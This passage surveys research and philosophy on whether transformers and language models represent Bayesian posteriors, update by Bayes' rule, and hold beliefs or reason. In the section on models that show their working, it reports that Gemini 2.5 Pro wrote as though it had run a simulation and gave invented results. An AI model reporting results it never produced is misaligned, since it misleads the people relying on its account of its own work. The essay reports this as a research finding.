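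Suppose the process stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state emits its own symbol 85% of the time. An observer who starts at the centre of the triangle and receives an A should give the three states probabilities of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a B follows, these should become about 36%, 59% and 5%. The points an ideal observer can reach in this way form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, and the same fractal appeared in the probe's output. It became sharper as the network trained. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the probe could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activity.

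They also used a process in which two random bits determine a third. An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible beliefs, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between beliefs in the network matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that would matter only later in the sequence. The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

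Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to do Bayesian updating. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) later trained transformers on processes with four hidden states and found that linear probes could read the posterior with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. But the probes did almost as well on an untrained network with random connections, and as well or better when given only the last four tokens. In a process whose state keeps changing, old evidence soon loses its value, so a few recent tokens nearly determine the posterior. The fit for Mess3 improved with training, so this can't fully explain that result, but a high R² alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

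Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, went back to the Mess3 network and tried to change the posterior encoded in its activity. An ordinary linear probe read this posterior almost perfectly, but moving the activity along the directions the probe had found hardly changed the network's predictions.

The cause was the way the probe chooses its weights. For each independent direction in the network's activity, the weight is

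covariance with the belief / (variance of the activity + penalty)

and an ordinary probe has no penalty. If the activity in some direction has a covariance of 0.001 with the belief and a variance of 0.0001, its weight is 10. A direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5 gets a weight of only 0.2. The probe therefore relies on faint directions that have almost no effect on the output. With a penalty of 0.1, the first weight falls to about 0.01 and the second hardly changes.

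A probe with a suitable penalty read the posterior less accurately, with an average squared error of 0.004 instead of 0.0001. But moving the network's activity along the probe's directions changed the predictions mostly as Bayes' rule requires. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by checking which probe steered the network best. A search that used only the effects of interventions found similar directions. Results from full-scale language models are mixed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports readable beliefs that affect predictions, while *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) includes a model in which the belief was easy to read but interventions failed entirely.

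So the Mess3 network contains something close to a posterior, and it affects the network's output. However, the intervention was at the last step before the output, and in Mess3 the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief exactly. An intervention at that step therefore can't distinguish a belief from a prediction about to be output. The process with the random bits would be a better test, because in it different beliefs can lead to the same prediction.

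Nobody has reported the full minimality test on this network. One difficulty with the test is that a flexible probe might recover the inputs from the faint directions. The network would then fail the strong version because of information that has no effect on its behavior.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other. Using linear probes, they recovered the beliefs about each agent from separate parts of the network's residual stream, with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence. This moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. However, they couldn't steer predictions this way for every process they tried.

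Keeping the beliefs separate also saves space. If one agent has three possible states and the other has four, a general joint distribution over the 12 combinations needs 11 numbers, while two separate distributions need only 2 + 3 = 5. In these processes the separate distributions lose no information, provided the agents' starting states are independent. But storing the posterior compactly doesn't show whether the network has discarded the inputs, as minimality requires.

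### A variable planted in ordinary text

Most text doesn't come from a process with three states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model, the teacher, write text under a hidden influence. At every token, Jerpelea pushed the teacher's activity in one of eight unrelated directions. From one token to the next, the direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The text looks natural, but someone with access to the teacher can calculate the exact posterior for which direction was active.

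Jerpelea then trained a second model, the student, on about 102 million tokens of this text. The student had 110 million parameters and no access to the teacher. A linear probe on the student reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction correctly 57.7% of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and an ideal observer with access to the teacher was right 76.2%.

As a control, Jerpelea trained another student on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so there was no ring to learn. Tested on the original text, this student still reached an R² of 0.41, which makes the original result look more modest. Most of the original student's score therefore comes from recognising which direction is active, and at most the remaining 0.08 comes from knowing how the direction tends to move. The two students scored the same in the part of each document before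 the first change of direction, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

The ring itself showed up more clearly in the student's activity. Jerpelea averaged the activity for each of the eight directions and looked for a circle among the averages. He used only tokens from before the first change, because activity from the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, lingers after each change and could produce a circle by itself. Of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the true order fitted best. In both control students, the true order ranked far from the top.

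This is good evidence that the student learned something about how the hidden variable moves. But a linear probe recovers only about half of the variation in the posterior, which doesn't establish that the representation is sufficient. This shortfall shouldn't count too heavily against the representation, since the ideal observer uses information that the student never had. The posterior is partly readable, but Jerpelea did no interventions, and nobody has shown that the student uses it. The strong version of minimality would be the wrong standard here, because the residual stream also has to carry everything else that helps predict the text.

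### A hidden common cause

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) comes closest to showing that a network uses a posterior. Its sequences consist of groups of three symbols, which stand for a cause and two effects. The cause is positive or negative with equal probability, and each effect matches it with a probability of 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on which of three sets of symbols, or contexts, is in use. The symbols in each group appear in random order, so the network often has to predict the cause from its effects.

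In the 80% context, one positive effect makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause is positive. Two positive effects make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, while one positive and one negative effect make them even. In log odds, each effect adds or subtracts the same amount.

The researchers trained 45 transformers with only 4,051 parameters each. In one context, they never trained the networks to predict the cause after both effects. The networks still made roughly the right prediction there, so they had learned a way of combining evidence in the other contexts and carried it over. Their errors in these cases were about ten times their overall average but much smaller than those of random predictions.

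The networks learned to approximate a sum by multiplying an average by a count. Attention roughly averages the evidence from the two effects, so two positive effects give the same position as a single one on what the researchers call the belief coordinate. This coordinate shows only whether the evidence is positive, negative or balanced. A later step, which rescales the activity to a standard size, makes the signal stronger when there have been two effects. In the context with missing training, this step amplified the signal too little, and the predictions were not confident enough.

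Mohammadpour and Franke then changed the belief coordinate directly. If a network uses a belief about the cause, this one change should affect two predictions. In the 80% context, after one positive effect, the probability of a positive cause is 80%, and the probability that the other effect will be positive is 68%. Raising the first to 90% should raise the second to 74%. The two predictions moved together approximately as Bayes' rule requires, most accurately in the 90% context.

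This is stronger evidence than the Mess3 intervention, because the researchers changed the activity before the final steps and checked two predictions. A network that had stored only a finished prediction about the cause would not be expected to change its prediction about the other effect by the right amount. So these networks use something very like a posterior.

The belief coordinate alone is not sufficient, since it doesn't distinguish one positive effect from two. Together with the count, it is approximately sufficient, except for the lack of confidence in the context with missing training. Nobody has tested minimality. Kalburge and Lengyel intend to apply their test to transformers, but none of the transformer studies described here reports using a probe to try to reconstruct all the inputs.

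These networks would be a good place to start testing whether a network keeps information that the posterior doesn't need. When one effect is positive and the other is negative, the odds are even regardless of which is positive. If a probe could tell which one was positive, the network would have kept such information. The researchers found that positive and negative values of both effects lie along almost the same direction, so any remaining difference is probably small. Even a successful probe would leave the weak version open, and researchers would then have to change the leftover information to see whether it had any influence.

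## Large language models

Unlike the small transformers' training sequences, the text that a large language model learns from does not come from a process that anyone designed. Researchers therefore either compare the model's posterior with the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods, or give it an artificial problem with a known answer.

### Agreement with its own numbers

Suppose a language model gives "nurse" and "pilot" the same probability when someone in a conversation is about to name their job. It also gives the sentence "I often work nights on a ward" eight times as high a probability from a nurse as from a pilot. If the person says that sentence before naming their job, the model should give "nurse" odds of 8 to 1 over "pilot", an update of 3 bits in log odds. If it gives odds of only 2 to 1, its update is 1 bit.

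In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) made 6,460 comparisons of this kind for each model. They obtained the prior, the likelihood and the posterior from separate runs, so that no answer could influence another. Their Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the updates a model made and the updates it should have made given its own likelihoods.

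The tested models came from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. All were base models, trained only to predict text, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters. The coefficient was generally higher for larger models. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5.

However, a correlation does not measure the size of the updates. A model that always updated by a third of the correct amount would have a correlation of 1. Every model in the study updated too little on average. Even for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 16 multiplied them by only about 4, and about a quarter of its updates went in the wrong direction.

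Some of this may have little to do with belief. The coefficient uses the probabilities of particular strings of words, and people may phrase a remark about night shifts differently if they have already named their job. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may be a poor guide to what would affect a model's actions.

### Remembering coin flips

Coin flips avoid this difficulty because the correct answer is known. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models, including Gemma 2, Phi-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All of them started with a bias towards heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped the base models, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Three example flips improved the predictions much more, though even 100 did not fully correct them.

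The researchers then changed the coin halfway through. It landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The tally counter from the earlier section, which gives every flip equal weight, did not match the models' predictions well. A forgetful version did better. Before adding each new flip, it multiplies both of its totals by a factor γ, so that old flips gradually lose their weight. The best value of γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. (Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model follow requests.)

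With these two values, the forgetful counter forgets old flips much faster for Gemma than for Mistral. After a long run of heads and then a single tail, its probability of heads on the next flip equals γ, which would be 91% for Mistral and 31% for Gemma. An ordinary tally counter that had received 100 heads and one tail would still give heads a probability of 98%.

Gupta and colleagues describe the models as making local Bayesian updates with a shortened memory. Some forgetting is sensible when a coin can change, as it is for a bacterium that may have turned around. But a counter with a γ of 0.31 does little more than repeat the last result. We can call it a good Bayesian only if we suppose that it expects the coin to change almost constantly. The researchers also fitted γ to each model's predictions, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

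If a coin's bias never changes, the order of the flips should not affect a Bayesian's estimate of it. Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* that language models' predictions are close to Bayesian when averaged over many orderings of the same evidence, but not for each ordering.

### When Bayes' rule gives worse answers

A language model can do better on a task by departing from Bayes' rule. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the models' own probabilities. The researchers conclude that those probabilities did not describe the world accurately.

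The medical test shows how this can happen. Suppose a model uses the correct prior of 1% and the correct detection rate of 90%, but a false positive rate of 1% when the true rate is 9%. Applying Bayes' rule exactly to these numbers gives a patient with a positive result a 47.6% chance of being ill, when the right answer is 9.2%. A rule that moves the log odds only half as far breaks Bayes' rule but gives 8.7%, which is much closer.

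So the small updates that Imran and colleagues found might sometimes help if the models' likelihoods are too extreme. Nobody has shown that this is why the updates are small. But neither a low coherence score nor a perfect one establishes how well a model handles evidence.

### Inferring without predicting

In Mohammadpour and Franke's tiny transformers, a single change to a belief about a hidden cause changed two predictions together. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found that larger language models often lack this connection. They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, three from the Llama 3 family and four from Qwen 2.5.

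In one task, a model received 50 film ratings from an unknown user. It had to work out which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. The researchers replaced the films' titles with neutral labels, so knowledge of films didn't help. They measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (no overlap).

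| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type and worse at predicting the rating. Comparing the models with the ideal reasoner is somewhat unfair to all of them, because they received only each type's average ratings, while the ideal reasoner also had information about how the ratings varied. But that can't explain why the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, since both had the same information. Some predictions improved when a model was told to assume the type it had found most likely, which suggests that it had not been fully using its own inference.

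The researchers also used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they talked with a simulated poster than when they only read the same facts, although an ideal reasoner would reach the same verdict either way.

When Samanta and colleagues tested models with coins, smaller models stayed too close to 50%, but larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The larger models' error is the opposite of the small updates in Imran's study, although the two groups tested some of the same model families. Imran's models were all base models, which may explain the difference. Samanta and colleagues cite earlier evidence that further training can make a base model overconfident.

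Long exchanges may also make a model's updates less Bayesian. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coherence coefficient to models playing games with hidden information and found this decline as the games went on.

### Training on educated guesses

Training can also improve how a model updates. Linlu Qiu and co-authors used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. After each round the assistant learns which flight the user preferred, so it can gradually infer what the user cares about. The researchers trained one copy of a model on the flights that users preferred, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the wrong ones.

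*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the results, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses made the same choice as that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the true answers. The original model's rate was close to the 33% expected from guessing. A likely reason for the difference between the trained copies is that the true answers in the early rounds depend on preferences that nobody could yet know, while the Bayesian guesses depend only on the evidence so far.

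A model should agree best with the assistant it learned to imitate, so the internal activations of the two copies are more informative. A linear probe could recover an approximation of the correct belief about the user from the middle layers of both copies, and was more accurate on the Bayesian copy. The probe recovered almost nothing from the original model given the same inputs, so the probe was not doing all the inference itself.

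The researchers then mixed in activity typical of a particular preference, such as a liking for cheap flights. In the Bayesian copy, the recommendations correctly changed or stayed the same with 77% accuracy. In the other copy, accuracy was 52%, about chance. Changing one layer at one position had no effect. The intervention had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens, so whatever this model uses as a belief is spread widely through the network.

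Finally, they gave the beliefs the probe had found to an exact calculator, which chose the best flight. With the Bayesian copy's beliefs, the calculator agreed with the ideal assistant 86% of the time, barely better than the copy's own 84%. With the beliefs of the copy trained on true answers, it agreed 78% of the time, well above that copy's own 69%, so that copy contained information about the user that it did not fully use. Samanta and colleagues had found the same gap between inferring and predicting, and training on Bayesian guesses nearly closed it, at least for flights.

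### Models that show their working

Most of these tests required a model to give its probabilities immediately. Many newer models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out lengthy working before they answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested what difference this makes in *From Prompts to Posteriors*.

In their main task, a model has to identify an invented protein from experimental results. Each version has eight kinds of protein with made-up names and properties, so it could not have appeared in any model's training data. The prompt contains the prior and all the probabilities needed to calculate the posterior. The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6. Without the reasoning mode, all five gave the right protein a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would.

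With reasoning mode on, the three newer models came very close to the exact posterior, regardless of how many results they had received. Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as the ideal reasoner did. The models wrote out the likelihoods and Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic. They often kept checking a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

A harder version has no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint, but then wrote as though it had run a simulation and reported invented results. When given a tool for running code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

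These results are a good reason not to rely on the older ones. The models in the studies by Imran, Gupta and Samanta date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest models in late 2026 are much more capable than these. But age is only part of the explanation, since Gemma 4 also failed when it had to answer immediately. Anyone who claims that a model is or isn't Bayesian should state whether it could write out its working first.

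Written working also changes the sense in which the model is Bayesian. When a model writes down a prior, multiplies it by a likelihood and uses the result in its next line, the posterior is explicit in the text, as it is in a cell of the medical spreadsheet. This doesn't show whether the network would hold a posterior if it wrote nothing.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities were consistent. Someone who gives an event a probability of 60% and its opposite 50% should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that together pay $1. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the models' answers usually allowed such a sure loss. Within one conversation, this happened in about 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. If having beliefs requires consistency, it may be better to attribute beliefs to a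 model in a particular conversation than to the model in general.

### One number behind sixteen answers

People break Bayes' rule and still have beliefs, and a model could too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether models have beliefs without testing how they update them. If a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, that one belief should help us predict many different things the model does, because it should affect the probability the model states, whether it recommends a test, and which bets it accepts.

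Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they put 16 different prompts to each of nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They then inferred a single number between 0 and 1, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

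log odds of "yes" = a + b × log odds of z

where a and b are constants for each prompt and b is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely.

The restriction to simple formulas matters because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, one number could encode any behaviour if any relation between z and the answers were allowed. The recorder raised the same problem, since an unrestricted interpretation map would let us read any belief into a list of test results. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible formulas and a version with two hidden numbers, but neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

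The single number worked well for the most capable models. When one case had a higher answer than another, the prediction usually ranked them correctly, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Less capable models were much harder to predict. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Some prompts described the same decision in different words. For example, a model might be told to say yes if an event's probability is above one third, or be offered a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. A consistent reasoner who cares only about the average number of points would answer both the same way. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet than to say yes, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. When the researchers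 fitted their formula to two of the areas, it predicted decisions in the third.

This is better evidence for belief than anything we had for the thermostat or the governor. The description is useful, as McCarthy and van Gelder both required, because it predicts answers to new prompts, and those answers would be hard to work out from the network's billions of parameters. The description could also have failed, and it did partly fail for the weaker models.

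But the medical spreadsheet would pass the same test if we added 16 cells that compare the posterior with different thresholds, since one number would predict all of them perfectly. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. They could accept that the sheet has a very limited belief, as McCarthy did for the thermostat. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a further condition for belief. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

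The test also doesn't require the degree of belief to be well founded or to follow Bayes' rule. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly notes that a decision maker can truthfully report beliefs that don't obey the laws of probability.

### Three arguments about spreadsheets

Updating like a Bayesian is not enough to show that a language model reasons, although people sometimes argue that it is. The four-cell spreadsheet follows Bayes' rule exactly, so if updating were enough for reasoning, the spreadsheet would reason better than Llama 3. The claim that language models update like Bayesians is also only partly true, since the same model may follow the rule closely in one setting and break it in another.

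A defender might reply that language models can weigh evidence about almost anything, in ordinary language, while the sheet handles one formula. That argument is more promising, but it relies much more on the models' range of abilities than on Bayesian updating.

The spreadsheet updates by Bayes' rule but doesn't reason, so updating isn't sufficient for reasoning. People also make the opposite mistake when they conclude from this that a language model that updates by Bayes' rule doesn't reason either. A calculator adds without knowing any tax law, but accountants, who also add, do know it. Likewise, a language model may do other things besides updating.

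A large language model can do some of the things that people had to do for the spreadsheet. In a version of Twenty Questions that Filbry and colleagues used, models chose their own questions and judged how well each animal fitted the answers. In the harder protein task, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a method and wrote the program. Rapaport complained that a pocket calculator can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers, but that complaint is much less convincing when applied to these models. Whether their abilities amount to reasoning depends on what reasoning requires.

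The remaining argument is that a language model is only a very large spreadsheet, and that since spreadsheets can't reason, language models can't either. It starts from a real Excel file containing GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The software developer Ishan Anand built the file for teaching, and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's ancestor GPT-2 jammed into 1.25GB Excel sheet* reported that it works. In Wisconsin School of Business' *AI Entrepreneur Ishan Anand Demystifies Large Language Models Through Hands-On Learning*, Anand explains that anyone who can read a spreadsheet can step through the file and see how the model works.

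According to Office Watch, the spreadsheet accepts at most ten tokens of input, so it can't hold the thousands of tokens of intermediate text that newer models write. But the argument doesn't depend on this practical limit, because a big enough spreadsheet could in principle do the arithmetic of any language model.

The claim that nothing a spreadsheet can calculate is reasoning would also apply to a simulated brain. Suppose neuroscientists had accurate equations for every neuron in someone's brain. A vast spreadsheet could solve them one step at a time, and its output would match what the person would have said. The claim implies that this simulation doesn't reason, even though it reproduces every step of the person's reasoning.

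John Searle would accept that conclusion. He held that a simulated brain doesn't think, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and that real brains think because of their physical powers. This position is consistent, but it already implies that no program is enough for a mind, so the Excel spreadsheet is only a vivid illustration of it. Someone who agrees with Chalmers would say that the simulated brain reasons if it preserves the real brain's pattern of causes, and would have to judge a spreadsheet running a language model by the same standard.

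The spreadsheet picture is persuasive partly because the spreadsheets we know are small. Most people are sure that a household budget doesn't think, but that gives them little reason to be sure about a sheet with billions of entries. Finding no reasoning in any single cell doesn't show that the whole sheet can't reason, since we wouldn't find any in a single neuron either.

### The word "reasoning"

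AI systems proved major open conjectures in 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson, who proposed the test for waterfalls that play chess, reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic calculations had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Since AI systems can reach results that people reach by reasoning, the dispute is about how they reach them and whether "reasoning" is the right word for it.

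Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what language models do. The definitions Højer surveys describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. But a transformer is mathematically a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state, in this case the limited stretch of text the model takes as input. The model is trained to match the statistics of its data, and nothing in that training forces it to follow logic. Højer thinks that when its output looks logical, the model is reproducing regularities in the data. Højer would therefore replace "reasoning" with "inference", which has an exact meaning in statistics and fewer associations with human thought.

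Højer also proposes two ways to measure how logical a model is. One is how much its predictions change when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic. The other is how often it fails to draw a conclusion that a rule of logic supports. A perfectly logical system would score zero on both.

"Inference" is a good word for what the medical spreadsheet does, and it wouldn't mislead anyone. The Markov description fits too many things to show that language models don't reason. A digital computer's next state depends only on its current state and input, if we count everything it has stored as part of its state. This is true even when the computer runs a theorem prover that never takes an invalid step. It may also be true of a brain, if we describe it in enough detail. Knowing that a system is a Markov process tells us what its next state depends on, but not whether the procedure that produces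 that state is logical.

Højer could answer that the theorem prover's logic is guaranteed and a language model's isn't. But people's logic isn't guaranteed either. Their choices often change when someone rewords a problem, and we still say that they reason, sometimes badly. If we don't require a guarantee, we have to decide how consistent a system must be, and Højer's own measures would help. Smolin and Wilder's test with reworded decisions is close to the first of these measures, and the strongest models were nearly consistent on it.

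It is also risky to infer what a model does from what its training rewards. If following a logical rule is the best way to predict the next line of a proof, training may produce a network that follows the rule. To find out whether it has, researchers need to look inside the network or intervene on it, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with flights.

Højer has better evidence from other researchers, who found in an experiment that written working can improve a model's answers on some tasks even when the working makes no sense. If so, even sensible working may not describe how a model reached its answer.

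However, the working does affect the answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several pieces of working about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. Differences between the pieces of working accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This doesn't show that the answers followed logically from the working, because nonsensical working could also influence them.

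A test with proteins could show whether a model's written steps carry out the inference. Researchers could change one likelihood halfway through the steps, let the model continue, and calculate what the final posterior should now be. If the model's answer moved by the right amount for many different changes, the written steps would be carrying out the inference. If the model kept giving the original answer, it might have corrected the error, or its answer might never have depended on the written steps. The next few lines after the change would probably show which.

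The choice of word would remain open even then. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a dialogue by Jessica on a statistics blog, satirizes this dispute. A speaker calls a model's probabilities "beliefs", and the audience objects. The speaker then tries "subjective distributions", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability vectors", and the audience objects to each. Some readers replied that the audience had a point, because "belief" encourages people to treat a chatbot as a person. That is a reasonable worry about how the public will understand the word, but it is not evidence about what the models do.

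## What reasoning and belief may require beyond updating

Whether language models reason depends on what reasoning requires, and the medical spreadsheet is a useful test of any answer. It follows Bayes' rule exactly, yet most people would say that it doesn't reason or believe anything. Philosophers have proposed several conditions that it might fail to meet. Dogs and toddlers would also fail some of these conditions, and language models might meet some.

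### Beliefs as predictive patterns

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Often there is an easier way, as when we predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as its makers intended. But if someone phones to say they are bringing a guest home for dinner, we predict what they will do from what they believe and want, and no other method would work nearly as well.

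This may seem too generous. Dennett points out that we could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by treating it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs to fit. The Bayesian description of Watt's governor has the same fault, because the researchers chose its constants to reproduce an equation they already had.

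Dennett thinks that whether someone has beliefs doesn't depend on whether an observer needs to attribute them. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so never need to ask what the broker believes. He thinks they would still miss something. The broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market would respond in the same way to all of them, whether or not any Martian noticed.

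Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact. A pattern in data is real if we can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. One of his examples is a picture of five black squares made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the printer gets 1% of the dots wrong, we can describe the squares briefly and then list the mistakes in about 73 more bits. If it gets 25% wrong, the mistakes take about 730 bits, so the pattern is still real but describing it saves much less, and if it gets half wrong, we save nothing.

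Describing something in terms of beliefs can save far more calculation. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to one simple rule. A pattern of about 10 trillion cells could work as a computer, and so could play chess. We could predict its next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or just by looking for a good move.

Attributing beliefs to the spreadsheet doesn't simplify our description of it, because its formula is already shorter than any description of its beliefs. It helps much more with strong language models, since Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a model's decisions from a single number. In a separate essay, Wilder warns that predictability is not enough, because we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. We also need a standard for what a rational agent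 would believe.

One such standard is that a belief should sum up everything the agent knows about a question. Suppose a model gives two patients the same probability of kidney disease, but only one of them has it. The model should be no more likely to order a test for the patient with the disease than for the other. If it is more likely to, its decision uses information that its supposed belief leaves out. Wilder reports that strong models come close to meeting this standard on simple tasks.

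Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would add the condition that we should explain behaviour by beliefs only if this brings together cases that no simpler description covers. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical is enough to explain the waving. But an animal may look for food in many ways and in response to many signs. If those episodes have nothing in common except that each was a way of getting food, we need to mention what the animal wants and thinks. Bennett's condition excludes thermostats and probably *E. coli* too, because "high receptor activity makes a tumble more likely" covers what the cell does.

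### Right answers from the wrong process

Dennett judges by behaviour, so a machine that behaves well for the wrong reasons would be a problem for him. Ned Block, who used pea plants to question Bayesian psychology, described such a machine in 1981. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could talk sensibly for an hour, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

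A clinic that looks up posterior probabilities on a prepared card uses a small version of this machine, though the card only has to cover a few test results.

Nobody could build the full machine. If there were just 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 40 turns, the list would contain 10^120 conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block answered that this doesn't matter to the question of what intelligence is. It matters a great deal, though, when we judge whether an actual system is intelligent, because no machine small enough to exist can store a reply to everything. If such a machine copes with a huge range of new problems, it must be working some of them out.

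If a language model produced the first proof of VP ≠ VNP, it could not have looked that proof up in a list of stored answers. But a model may have memorised the answers to familiar questions, so a correct answer to a textbook problem is weak evidence that it worked anything out.

### Links to other beliefs

If the inner process matters, we need to know what kind of process would count. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe the role most functionalists give a belief. Evidence tends to produce the belief, the belief tends to produce actions that would satisfy the person's desires if it were true, and the person relies on it when thinking about anything it is relevant to. The posterior in cell A4 plays only a small part of this role, since evidence changes it but only one other row uses it.

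Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses examples from human psychology to explain why such limited states don't seem to be beliefs. In experiments by Julesz, people viewed two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one with each eye. When Julesz shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must have registered the shift, but the viewers had no idea why they saw depth.

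Stich calls the visual system's record of the shift "subdoxastic", which means that it helps to produce a belief without being one. People can't normally report such states or become conscious of them, and the states lead to very few conclusions. Suppose a friend has promised to buy lunch if the dots have moved. Someone who believes they have will expect lunch, but the record in the visual system leads only to a judgement about depth. By this standard, the log odds in Deneve's neuron are subdoxastic at best, because they affect only the timing of one cell's firing.

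Stich's view allows a system to infer without believing. Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference all the way from the retina, and that only beliefs can take part in inference. He concluded that even the stimulation of a retina counts as a belief. Stich agrees that perception may well involve inference, but would rather give up the assumption that only beliefs can take part in it. If he is right, we could accept that a neuron makes inferences and still deny that it believes anything.

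People's beliefs are not perfectly connected either. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe theories on which the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, so changing one need not change others that logically depend on it. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* considers someone who consciously judges that a certain rule of grammar holds. This person also believes that if the rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken, but isn't disposed to conclude that he is. It seems more natural to say this person believes the rule and fails to reason from it than to say they don't believe it. If so, a state can be a belief even when it is cut off from inference.

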